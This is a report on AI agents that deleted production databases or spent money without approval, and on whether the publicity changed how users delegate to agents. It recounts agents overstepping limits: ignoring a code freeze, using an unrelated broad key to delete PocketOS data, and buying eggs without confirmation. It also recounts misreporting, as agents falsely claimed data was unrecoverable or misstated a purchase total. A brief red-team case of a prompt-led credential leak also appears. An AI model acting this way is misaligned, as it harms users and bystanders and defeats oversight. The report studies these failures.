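# Do Public Failures of AI Agents Make Users More Cautious?

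## What over-delegation is, and how users can respond to a failure

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or buying things, on a user's behalf. Chatbot users read an answer and then decide what to do, while agent users describe a goal and let the software carry out the steps, often many in a row, with more or less supervision. Programmers were early users of agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface for developers.

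In 2025 and 2026, several AI agents did serious damage in public view, deleting live databases, causing outages and spending money without approval. Each failure was a warning to people who ran similar tools with similar settings, but it is not obvious that the warnings made them more cautious. They might rely on agents less, add safeguards and carry on, or blame the accident on one careless person and give their own agents more freedom.

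Over-delegation means giving an agent more access or freedom than its reliability and the possible damage justify. Whether a decision counts as over-delegation doesn't depend on its outcome. If a developer should not have left an agent alone with a production database (the live data a business runs on), doing so was over-delegation even on days when nothing went wrong.

### How an agent comes to have its access

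Much of an agent's power comes from the account it runs under. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's machine and can reach its files, command line and network without the user explicitly handing anything over. Anthropic says in *How we contain Claude across products* that a coding agent is of limited use without that access. In February 2026, as an exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it, among routine set-up steps, to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. It could read the credentials because they were in a folder that the colleague's account could open.

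Other agents act through keys, inherited permissions or a stored payment card. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 publicly documented failures of deployed agents, and in some of the best known, the agent had far more access than the job required. A coding agent deleted the production database of the firm PocketOS using a key for managing web domains that could also delete live data. Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve production changes. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen with his card.

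The user also hands over discretion. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that an instruction such as "fix a piece of code" leaves the agent to decide on the plan, the individual actions and the final report.

If a developer asks a coding agent to fix a checkout bug in an online shop, the agent might edit three files and then try to delete an old table from the shop's live database. The usual controls handle this differently. With permission prompts on, the program stops before the delete command so the developer can approve or refuse it. Auto-approve lets actions go ahead without a prompt. In Claude Code, the developer can turn it on for file edits alone, so the three edits go through but the database command still needs approval. In auto mode, a second AI model decides whether to allow actions in the developer's place. Anthropic says this model blocks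 production migrations and the deletion of stored resources that the agent did not create by default. Bypass mode turns off all but a few prompts, such as the one for erasing the user's whole home folder, so the agent deletes the table before anyone has read the command.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, regardless of who approved the command. If the sandbox has no connection to the live database, the deletion fails. A checkpoint is a saved state that the developer can return to after an error. Claude Code makes one before each of the user's prompts, so the developer can reverse the three edits. But Anthropic warns that checkpoints cover only the changes an agent makes with its file-editing tools, not those it makes through the command line. The shop can recover the lost table only if it has a backup.

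### Autonomy and risk

Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person approving or watching each step. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a choice developers make separately from how capable the agent is. They rank it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They also describe an agent that does sums in the background all day without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool. This agent has high autonomy but can do almost no harm.

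Whoever bears the loss from an accident cares about a task's expected loss, which is the chance that the agent makes a harmful error, multiplied by the damage it could do, multiplied by the share of that damage that nobody can undo. Better models and careful review before approving actions lower the chance of an error. Sandboxes and credentials with limited permissions reduce the damage an agent could do, and backups reduce the share that is permanent. Autonomy is risky when an error could do serious damage that is hard to reverse.

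A hypothetical example shows how these factors trade off. Suppose a developer approves every command of an agent with access to live data, and one task in 1,000 still goes wrong, causing $200,000 of damage, 90% of it permanent. The expected permanent loss is $180 per task. The developer then moves the agent into a sandbox with a test copy of the data and stops reading its commands. Errors become ten times as common, but each now causes only $500 of damage, 10% of it permanent. Although the agent has more autonomy, the expected permanent loss falls by a factor of 360, to 50 cents per task.

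The formula gives an average, but a thousand good days do not make up for a small firm losing its only customer database. The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that tried out a gym's booking system for its user, removed another member from a waiting list and could not put that person back. A user who counts only their own losses will let an agent do more than the other people it affects would like.

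*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from the oil company ExxonMobil, turns similar reasoning into a procedure. Reviewers first rate what an agent is technically able to do, which sets the most autonomy it can be given. They then choose how much autonomy to allow in use, going below that limit if the risk is unacceptable. A highly capable agent may therefore get less freedom than a weaker one with a tight scope. The framework gives heavy weight to whether an agent's actions can be undone. It treats a coding agent that saves its changes to version control as reversible, but not an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, applies the idea to single actions. Its reviewing model is supposed to let the agent act freely when the stakes are low and slow it down before a consequential step.

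Some researchers see a tighter link between autonomy and danger. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) says risk rises with autonomy, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) says more autonomy always means less frequent or weaker oversight. Both are right if the agent's reach stays the same, so the disagreement is largely about how reach changes in practice. Anthropic's experience points both ways. The benign case is its sandbox for Claude Code, which cut permission prompts by 84% while giving the agent more freedom inside a firmer boundary. But the company also says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It believes failures have become less likely while the possible damage has kept growing. This is a vendor's judgment, and the company gives no figure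 for how the two balance out.

### Four responses to someone else's failure

A developer who reads that another company's agent deleted a database can stop using agents, restrict them, carry on unchanged, or give them more freedom. This report uses three terms for the effects of such a failure. Deterrence means that people who hear of the failure limit agents' risky autonomy more than they otherwise would. Repair means that the failure leads to new safeguards while autonomy stays the same or grows. Normalization means that people come to accept failures as ordinary, so risky autonomy continues or grows.

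| Response | Example | Trace in usage data | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | The developer cancels the subscription | Fewer active accounts and sessions | Deterrence |
| Restrict | The developer takes away the production key or turns prompts back on | Less bypass mode, narrower keys, more manual approvals | Deterrence; repair if a new safeguard lets autonomy stay or grow |
| Carry on | The developer changes nothing | No break in the earlier trend | Normalization, if the use was risky and the developer knew of the failure |
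| Extend | The developer switches to bypass mode | More auto-approval, longer unattended runs, wider keys | Normalization; repair if a new safeguard came first |

Deterrence is defined relative to what users would otherwise have done, which may differ from what they did before. If the autonomy users give agents would have doubled in a year, but a scandal limits the increase to 50%, the scandal has deterred them even though autonomy still rose.

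Restriction is hard to classify because it can count as both repair and deterrence. A developer who builds a sandbox after reading about a failure, then lets the agent run overnight inside it, has made a repair. If the sandbox actually cuts the agent off from live data, it also reduces risky autonomy, so building it counts as deterrence. If the developer instead relies on checkpoints to protect a database, which checkpoints do not cover, the expected loss stays the same.

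Many users restrict their agents by giving them instructions. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users how they would respond to various failures, new instructions to the agent were the most common longer-term remedy, at 36% of those proposed, ahead of changed permissions and manual checking. (The failures were the participants' own or hypothetical, so this is only indirect evidence about reactions to news.) Instructions are a weak barrier. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. Anthropic cautions that auto mode can lose a boundary the user stated in conversation when the program condenses a long session, and recommends a fixed rule for a hard guarantee. A survey respondent who reports being more careful now may therefore have only added one sentence to a prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection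 Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests standing rules for people without a software background, sorted by everyday consequence, such as spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Changes to rules of that kind would be far better evidence of caution than a user's general statement.

Doing nothing is also ambiguous, because the user may never have heard of the failure or may already keep the agent away from anything valuable. Default settings can also change. Recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode, while older ones started with manual prompts, so someone who never chose a setting now grants more autonomy than before.

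### The average user and the least cautious user

A warning can make most users more careful and still leave most of the risk in place. Suppose 990 careful users each have an expected loss of $1 a month and ten reckless users each have one of $500, for a total of $5,990. If a public failure leads all the careful users to halve their risk and the reckless ones ignore it, 99% of users have responded, but the total falls by only about 8%. If instead five of the reckless users cut their risk to zero and nobody else changed, the total would fall by about 42%. These figures are invented, but the same pattern holds in any population where a few users carry most of the risk.

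Usage data show that the longest agent runs can grow much longer while the typical run stays about the same. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median stayed at around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes to over 45. Long runs are not dangerous in themselves, and Anthropic counted stretches of work rather than people, so we can't conclude from this that a minority of users is reckless. Irreversible actions are also rare. Claude, acting as the classifier, judged 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 agent actions to be irreversible, or about 8,000 actions, though some may have been tests.

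Another reason to expect the riskiest users to be hard to reach is that those in bypass mode have largely continued past an explicit warning already. Claude Code shows the warning the first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, and the user must accept responsibility to go on. Later sessions skip it. To change these users' behavior, a news story about a stranger's database would have to be more persuasive than that warning.

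### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Agents improve while incidents accumulate. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues analyzed, the share of reported failures in which an agent departed from its instructions or plan fell from about 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026. These are shares of complaints, not failure rates, so they cannot prove that agents became safer. But a user who loosened the controls during those months may have been reacting to a better tool, in which case the rise in autonomy would be weak evidence that users ignored the news. Growth in use alone also produces more incidents, so incidents and autonomy can rise together without either affecting the other.

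Usage statistics can change because new users arrive, even if existing users behave as before. Claude Code's longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or because people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work, but it has not shown which was responsible. A publicized failure that fits the timing could probably be found too. Showing that it made users more cautious would take records that follow the same people before and after the failure, and compare those who heard of it with similar users who did not, on the same model with the same default settings.

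Not all failures become public. Wang and colleagues compared the incidents with "agent" in their titles in two large public databases, 20 in one and 16 in the other, and found only six in both. Failures that a company catches internally rarely reach either database, but they can still change the behavior of the people who experienced them, so usage records will contain reactions to accidents that nobody outside the company knows about.

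## Case reports: deleted databases and cloud outages

Four failures of coding agents between July 2025 and April 2026 became public in enough detail to trace what followed. In each case, an agent with access to live systems deleted something people were using. Most accounts come from the victims and the companies involved, who often disagree about who was at fault.

### Replit and Jason Lemkin, July 2025

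Replit lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent, even if they can't program. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, tried it in July 2025 and posted about his progress every day. At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use, so the agent could change live records while it was still developing the app. SaaStr later wrote that it never occurred to the team that testing and live use shared a database.

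Only an instruction barred the agent from changing the database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and by SaaStr's count he gave the agent eleven separate warnings in capital letters. After some of its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the live database and wiped 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, dates the deletion to July 18. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data. SFist (2025) reported that Replit restored the database from a backup.

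Lemkin blamed Replit at first and wrote that he would never trust it again. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised a post-mortem. The Stack, a technology news site, was less sympathetic to Lemkin and quoted a description of Replit's rollback feature, which already covered database changes.

Lemkin was using Replit again within days. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, dates his return to July 22 and gives two reasons: other platforms would not be much better, and he now knew Replit better. On the same day, Lemkin warned others that agents cannot be trusted and that users must know exactly what data an agent can touch. SaaStr's written advice to companies was similarly careful, recommending such tools for prototypes and non-critical software and traditional methods for anything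 the business depended on.

That caution did not last. By late 2025, SaaStr was running more than ten live apps built with Replit's agent, and people had used the apps over 750,000 times (SaaStr, 2025). Lemkin described the agent as a member of the team and now blamed the July failure on an overambitious first project and an immature agent. He had just given a talk at Replit, which also uses SaaStr as a customer success story, so his enthusiasm is partly promotional. Still, running that many live apps went against his own advice.

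Replit's main change was to give each app separate development and live databases, with the agent limited to the development one by default. Masad announced this on July 20, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes it as a beta release prompted by the backlash. According to SaaStr, Replit also improved its rollback feature, added a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything, and gave the agent access to Replit's documentation so that it would stop giving wrong answers about recovery. SaaStr doubted that any of this could enforce a code freeze. The built-in separation also may not protect outside databases that users connected themselves, so Replit now advises users to check whether their app relies on one.

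This is close to a textbook repair, since more delegation followed a new safeguard. But the safeguard may not be why Lemkin stayed. Although he praised the changes on July 20 as "mega improvements", two days later he gave familiarity and the lack of a better alternative as his reasons.

### Amazon and Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to track their cloud costs. Kiro was working with an engineer's elevated permissions. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the service was interrupted for 13 hours.

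The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) broke the story in February 2026. Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said it had received no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Decoder (2026) that, by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action.

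In its statement, Amazon disputes the cause and scale of the interruption but does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The factual conflict is over an earlier outage, which three employees told the newspaper had involved Q Developer, another Amazon coding tool. Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false.

Amazon blamed a person for the December outage, but it also introduced numerous safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The peer review requirement appears to close the gap that let Kiro bypass the usual two-person approval. Meanwhile, the Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. A developer could meet that target by asking a chatbot one question a week, without giving an agent any autonomy. But an Amazon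 engineer who read about the outage and wanted to stop using AI tools entirely would have been going against a target that management was monitoring.

Amazon's retail site then had several serious outages in one week in March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one as a six-hour failure that blocked checkout and account access for millions of customers. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a memo that required senior staff to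 sign off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune that it had not introduced new approval requirements.

It is even less clear how ordinary engineers at Amazon responded. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer said that people had become so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing code. This is only one person's account, but it came about three months after the Kiro outage and describes skipping code review becoming normal at a company that had officially tightened its rules.

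### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose free courses on data engineering and machine learning have attracted more than 100,000 people. His subjects include Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to written instructions. Terraform records everything it manages in a "state file", and its destroy command deletes everything listed there.

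On the evening of February 26, 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website. He told the agent to put the new site in the same Terraform project as his live course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had recommended keeping them separate. He was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the live platform and planned to build about a hundred resources instead of five or six. The agent began creating them while Grigorev was still taking this in.

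Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the new duplicates, leaving production alone. While it did so, he copied over an archive from the old laptop. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, which replaced the nearly empty record with one that listed the whole live platform, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent then suggested a single destroy command instead of deleting the duplicates one by one, and he let it run. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the network, the servers and every automated snapshot.

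Grigorev paid for a higher tier of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a snapshot that customers cannot see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the recovered database had 1,943,200 rows.

In his post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, likewise blamed improper supervision. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with the incident-response software maker Rootly, Grigorev said that he had been running Claude Code in bypass mode, which is why it was creating resources before he had finished reading the plan. The post-mortem left out this important detail.

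Grigorev cut back his agent's freedom more clearly than anyone else in these four cases. He no longer lets Claude Code run commands or write files for Terraform work. It may propose a plan, which he reviews and carries out himself. He also added backups that Terraform doesn't control, a nightly test that restores the database from its backup, and deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He moved the state file to shared storage so that changing laptops would not cause the same confusion.

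But he restricted agents only for Terraform commands. He told Rootly that he did not want to go back to the old way, because agents save so much time. He also said that an agent should have no path to production, but that he accepts the risk in his own case because full separation is too much overhead for one person. He said his remaining problem is overconfidence in his own Terraform skills. His response therefore combines deterrence, for Terraform commands, with repair that leaves some of the original risk in place.

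Grigorev named no change by Anthropic or AWS. Fortune reported that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment by publication. There is no sign that his accident was the reason for Claude Code's newer default, auto mode.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for a key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. A single command deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

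PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The firms bore much of the damage, though none had chosen to use the agent.

Crane's post on X about the deletion had drawn more than 6.8 million views by April 29. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane blamed the two vendors. He accused Cursor of marketing safeguards that did not work, and pointed out that he had used the most capable model available with explicit safety rules. He blamed Railway for running a deletion without confirmation, keeping backups in the same volume as the data, and issuing keys with far more power than their purpose required. The "confession" in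 the title is a list of broken rules that the agent generated when Crane asked for an explanation. The list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, but Crane's complaint that written rules failed to prevent the deletion does not depend on it.

Railway accepted part of the blame. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned key had called an old endpoint that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. In the company's own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also conceded that although narrower keys existed, the process for creating a key did not make clear which type to choose, and the easiest path produced one with more access than the work required. Crane had written that every key was effectively all-powerful. Railway's list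 of key types suggests he was wrong, although most types limit where a key works and not what it can do there.

ABC News, which published Leib's article, asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reported no answer from either. The article says Cursor adopted new guardrails, but the ones it describes are Railway's.

Crane kept using agents. He told ABC he was still "extremely bullish" on AI, would use it every day for everything the company did, and thought it would be stupid not to. He also said he had thought his company was protected and that people do not fully understand the risks. He had advised other Railway customers to check the scope of their keys and keep copies of their data elsewhere, but he did not tell ABC whether he had reduced what his own agents could do.

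Railway restricted a few dangerous actions while making it easier to hand agents the rest. Within a week, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a May 1 announcement, said that volumes deleted through Railway's programming interface would now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through the website already did. It gave the deletion by an AI agent as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of keys clearer. It kept promoting its services for agents, with a chat assistant and a connection that uses short-lived keys. According to its current documentation, one command for deleting files on Railway does not run when an AI agent calls it.

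Another Railway customer had a similar but less publicized failure on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked Railway for help after deleting the wrong volume through the same programming interface. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the website. The thread later closed automatically as "solved". Crane, however, had his data back 30 minutes after he and Cooper connected, from disaster backups that Railway says it keeps for every customer. The cases may differ in ways outsiders can't see, and Cooper said the improvements under discussion were already in development. But an earlier customer had lost live data to the same flaw, and Railway fixed it only after millions of people had read about it.

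### Was it user error?

Amazon is partly right, because an account with too much access is dangerous whoever uses it. Narrower access would have prevented the damage whatever the agent tried to do. People with the same access can make the same mistakes. The Railway customer who lost a volume on April 13 described the loss as their own error and mentioned no agent.

The argument leaves out how often the error occurs. An agent may be more likely than an engineer to use a permission it should not have. Abdelwahab says that what an agent does is less closely tied to what a person asks for than when the person types the command. Grigorev, while taking the blame, similarly said that if he had been working by hand, he would not have unpacked the live state file and then run a destroy command, because he knows exactly what that does. Both claims are plausible, but no one in these cases measured how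 often agents and engineers with the same access make destructive mistakes. Without that comparison, neither Amazon nor its critics can show whether the involvement of AI was a coincidence.

User error also means different things depending on whether the user could have prevented the damage.

| Case | Missing safeguard | Could the user have added it? | Who added it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate test and live databases | Not through Replit's built-in database | Replit |
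| Kiro | Correctly limited role and peer review | Yes, since Amazon controlled both | Amazon |
| DataTalks.Club | Independent backups and deletion protection | Yes | Grigorev |
| PocketOS | Narrower key | Yes, but the process did not make the choice clear | Railway promised clearer choices |
| PocketOS | Delay on deletions through the programming interface | No | Railway |

The label fits Grigorev and Amazon best. It fits Lemkin worst, since he did not know that the agent was working on live data and Replit offered no built-in alternative. Crane falls in between. He could have arranged current backups with a second provider, which would have made Saturday's recovery much easier. But he was also relying on a domain key to do only what he had made it for.

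Some people who read about Crane's failure drew lessons that did not involve changing their own practices. In a FreeBSD forum thread with the same title as his post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, one person asked who would give an agent enough control to delete vital data and all the backups, and another replied, "Play stupid games, win stupid prizes". A third could not believe the story, because their own agent was confined to one project and they kept six copies of their work. If that description is accurate, this person had good reason to feel safe. Others thought the provider should make it much harder to delete a customer's data.

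A more worrying reply appeared on Railway's own forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread started by sungkhum. Someone wrote that you should be fine as long as you don't leave your production key in a random file "like this guy did". Crane could have said the same thing the day before his accident, because as far as he knew, the file held a key for managing domains. A reader who checks only for keys they think of as production keys would miss the kind that caused the damage. Psychologists study how people distance themselves from other people's accidents in this way, and blaming the victim makes it easier. But another person in the thread had added an extra backup system after reading Crane's post.

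Giving careful instructions or being an expert doesn't set a reader apart from these victims either. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, Grigorev had told the agent to leave production alone, and Crane had written safety rules into his project. Grigorev teaches the tool that destroyed his platform, and the Kiro outage involved AWS's own engineers. Rootly's summary of Grigorev's case describes a chain of steps that each seemed reasonable at the time. Someone reading the story afterwards knows which step to avoid, so the mistake looks more obvious to them than it did to Grigorev.

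### The failures and readers that leave no record

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed on live systems without harm, or the accidents that went unreported. Incident databases don't provide these counts either. The monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, collects its cases automatically from news coverage, so it includes the accidents that journalists chose to report. Its summaries can also overstate the damage. AI-generated text in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the loss as permanent, although Replit restored the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports significant data loss without mentioning the recovery. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* covers the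 PocketOS case more carefully and attributes the details to press reports. Estimates of the severity of agent failures based on the OECD entries alone would be too high.

The victims who kept using agents are also an unusual group. They all had professional reasons to continue. Lemkin publishes advice on AI for software companies, Grigorev sells training in AI engineering, and Amazon sells Kiro. Crane runs a small software company and thinks AI is essential to its work. The three who lost databases also got their data back, each from a backup that the agent or the provider's screens had indicated was gone. They might have reacted differently to a permanent loss.

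One less prominent user did lose files. In August 2025, fegome90-cmd (2025) reported on Cursor's forum, in *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command ('rm -rf ~') During Development Session*, that a command from the agent had erased personal documents. Asked whether the problem stopped them from using Cursor, they answered that it was unusable. The reply recommended running the agent in an isolated environment, turning off automatic execution or allowing only approved commands, and the thread closed 22 days later. The user's answer may describe how serious the bug was rather than a decision to leave, and there is no follow-up. People who quit after an accident have little reason to post about it again, while those who stay may go on to give talks.

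Almost nothing is known about how most people who saw these posts reacted. Lemkin's thread about the deletion had nearly 2.5 million views and Crane's post had several million, but the recorded reactions come from a few dozen people who chose to comment. Railway could count how many customers replaced account-wide keys with narrower ones in the week after Crane's post and compare that with an ordinary week.

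## Case reports: purchases and bills nobody approved

Some agents can spend money, either through a saved payment card or through an account that charges by the token, the small unit of text by which AI companies measure use. In four cases, the payer, the amount and at least part of what happened next are known. In two of them, an agent bought something or gave it away, and the other two losses were charges for running the AI.

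### Operator and the eggs, February 2025

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator, which worked through a web browser, was then in preview for customers paying $200 a month. Fowler logged in to his grocery delivery accounts so that it could search. He didn't realize then that this also let Operator use the credit cards saved there. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later he got a notification from his card's app about a new Instacart purchase.

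The eggs cost $13.19, according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). Delivery, a tip and other fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator had already found eggs for $5.99 on another site, though with a $20 minimum order. It reported the purchase only afterwards and gave the total as $19.68.

OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, but this time it didn't ask. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company had begun making the confirmation requirements stricter. Fowler's column mentions no refund, so he apparently paid for the eggs himself.

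In September 2025, OpenAI let people buy products inside ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), the user clicks a "Buy" button and confirms the order, shipping and payment details. This gave ChatGPT less autonomy than Operator had, but no evidence links the design to the egg purchase. The egg story stayed in circulation, and AARP, the American organization for older people, cited it in an article on shopping agents as an early failure of a technology that was "still green".

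Several other well-documented failures of this kind were deliberate tests. Hannah Fry, a British mathematician, gave an agent a real credit card, and it spent about $100 trying to buy paperclips, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly*. Wall Street Journal journalists talked a shopkeeping agent in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). People who give an agent money to see what happens are prepared to lose it, so their reactions are a poor guide to how ordinary customers would react.

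### Lobstar Wilde, February 2026

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, announced on February 20, 2026, that he had given a crypto wallet to an agent called Lobstar Wilde. Its job was to turn $50,000 into $1 million. Soon afterwards, a stranger on X asked the agent for 4 units of SOL, a widely traded cryptocurrency, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent instead sent the stranger its entire holding of its own memecoin, a cryptocurrency traded mostly as a joke or a gamble.

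The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) traces the accidental transfer to a crash. The agent lost its record of what it already owned but kept its access to the wallet, so it mistook the whole balance for a recent purchase. Nothing stopped it from sending everything in one transfer.

The headline figure of $441,000 overstates the loss. According to Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, the tokens were worth $250,000 when they were transferred and rose above $420,000 only later. The recipient sold them for about $40,000 because there were too few buyers. Still, Pash had no bank or card company to appeal to. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) treats the case as a warning about irreversible transactions.

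Few onlookers seem to have taken it that way. Crypto News Australia called it one of the funniest recent stories in crypto, and the tokens' price went up. The agent kept giving tokens to users who completed tasks for it.

### Branden Jenkins's weekend, August 2026

Branden Jenkins runs Maxio, a software company. He was at dinner, writing code with Claude on his phone, when he checked his usage and saw that the weekend's work had cost $1,000. He had set his account to charge his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. Many of his staff have to ask for more when they reach their limit, but he had exempted himself from that rule.

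Jenkins told Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, that much of the waste came from the agent's own mistakes and from long conversations in which he kept approving suggestions until the project went in a direction he didn't want. He had approved the steps without checking their cost.

He got no refund, and complained that Claude has no button for disputing a charge. Afterwards he began sending simple tasks to cheaper models and installed a tool that makes the AI answer in short, blunt sentences, which he estimates cuts token use by 70%. Lichtenberg mentions no change to the automatic refill. Jenkins saw no reason to use agents less, and agreed that an occasional surprise bill is like a tax on using them.

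### Amazon's author-matching job, July 2026

Amazon used Claude to match author records with product listings in its store. The job cost $1.8 million, ran 860% over budget and failed, and nobody noticed the overspending for five months. The Financial Times reported it in late July, after senior engineers described the case to colleagues at a staff meeting. The engineers also described an auditing tool that went about $541,000 over budget and a delivery project that added $134,000, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*.

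The author-matching job may have been closer to a conventional program that calls an AI model than to an agent choosing its own steps. But it could still run up a bill as an agent can, because each call to the model cost money and nobody had to approve the calls. A serious bug often crashes ordinary software, but a badly configured AI job can keep running, and its owner may not notice the problem until the monthly invoice arrives.

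The Next Web points out that Amazon's own cloud business sells tools for reducing such costs, and that Amazon could have used a model at a third of the price. Even with the cheaper model and a half-price rate for bulk work, the job would have cost about $300,000, far over the budget of a little under $190,000 that an 860% overrun implies. A spending cap that stopped the job when the budget ran out would have limited the loss with any model.

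Amazon is now building automated caps of this kind, although a spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI* accused critics of "cherry-picking small, isolated examples". Amazon also played down the Kiro outage while tightening its controls, so its public statements are a poor guide to how seriously it took either failure.

### How lost money differs from lost data

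People might learn faster from a bill than from a deleted database, because a bill shows how much they lost and can sometimes be refunded. Knowing the amount does help. Jenkins could see what his weekend had cost and estimate how much his new habits would save. Crane, at PocketOS, had no comparable figure for the Saturday when car rental firms could not find their bookings.

But a bill is not always easy to see. Fowler's card company alerted him within minutes, while Amazon took five months to notice. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and customers felt the effects the next day. Automatic cost controls can also react too slowly. Practitioners cited in Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* say cloud billing runs about a day behind what agents spend. A limit that depends on billing data could let an agent overspend for a day before it takes effect.

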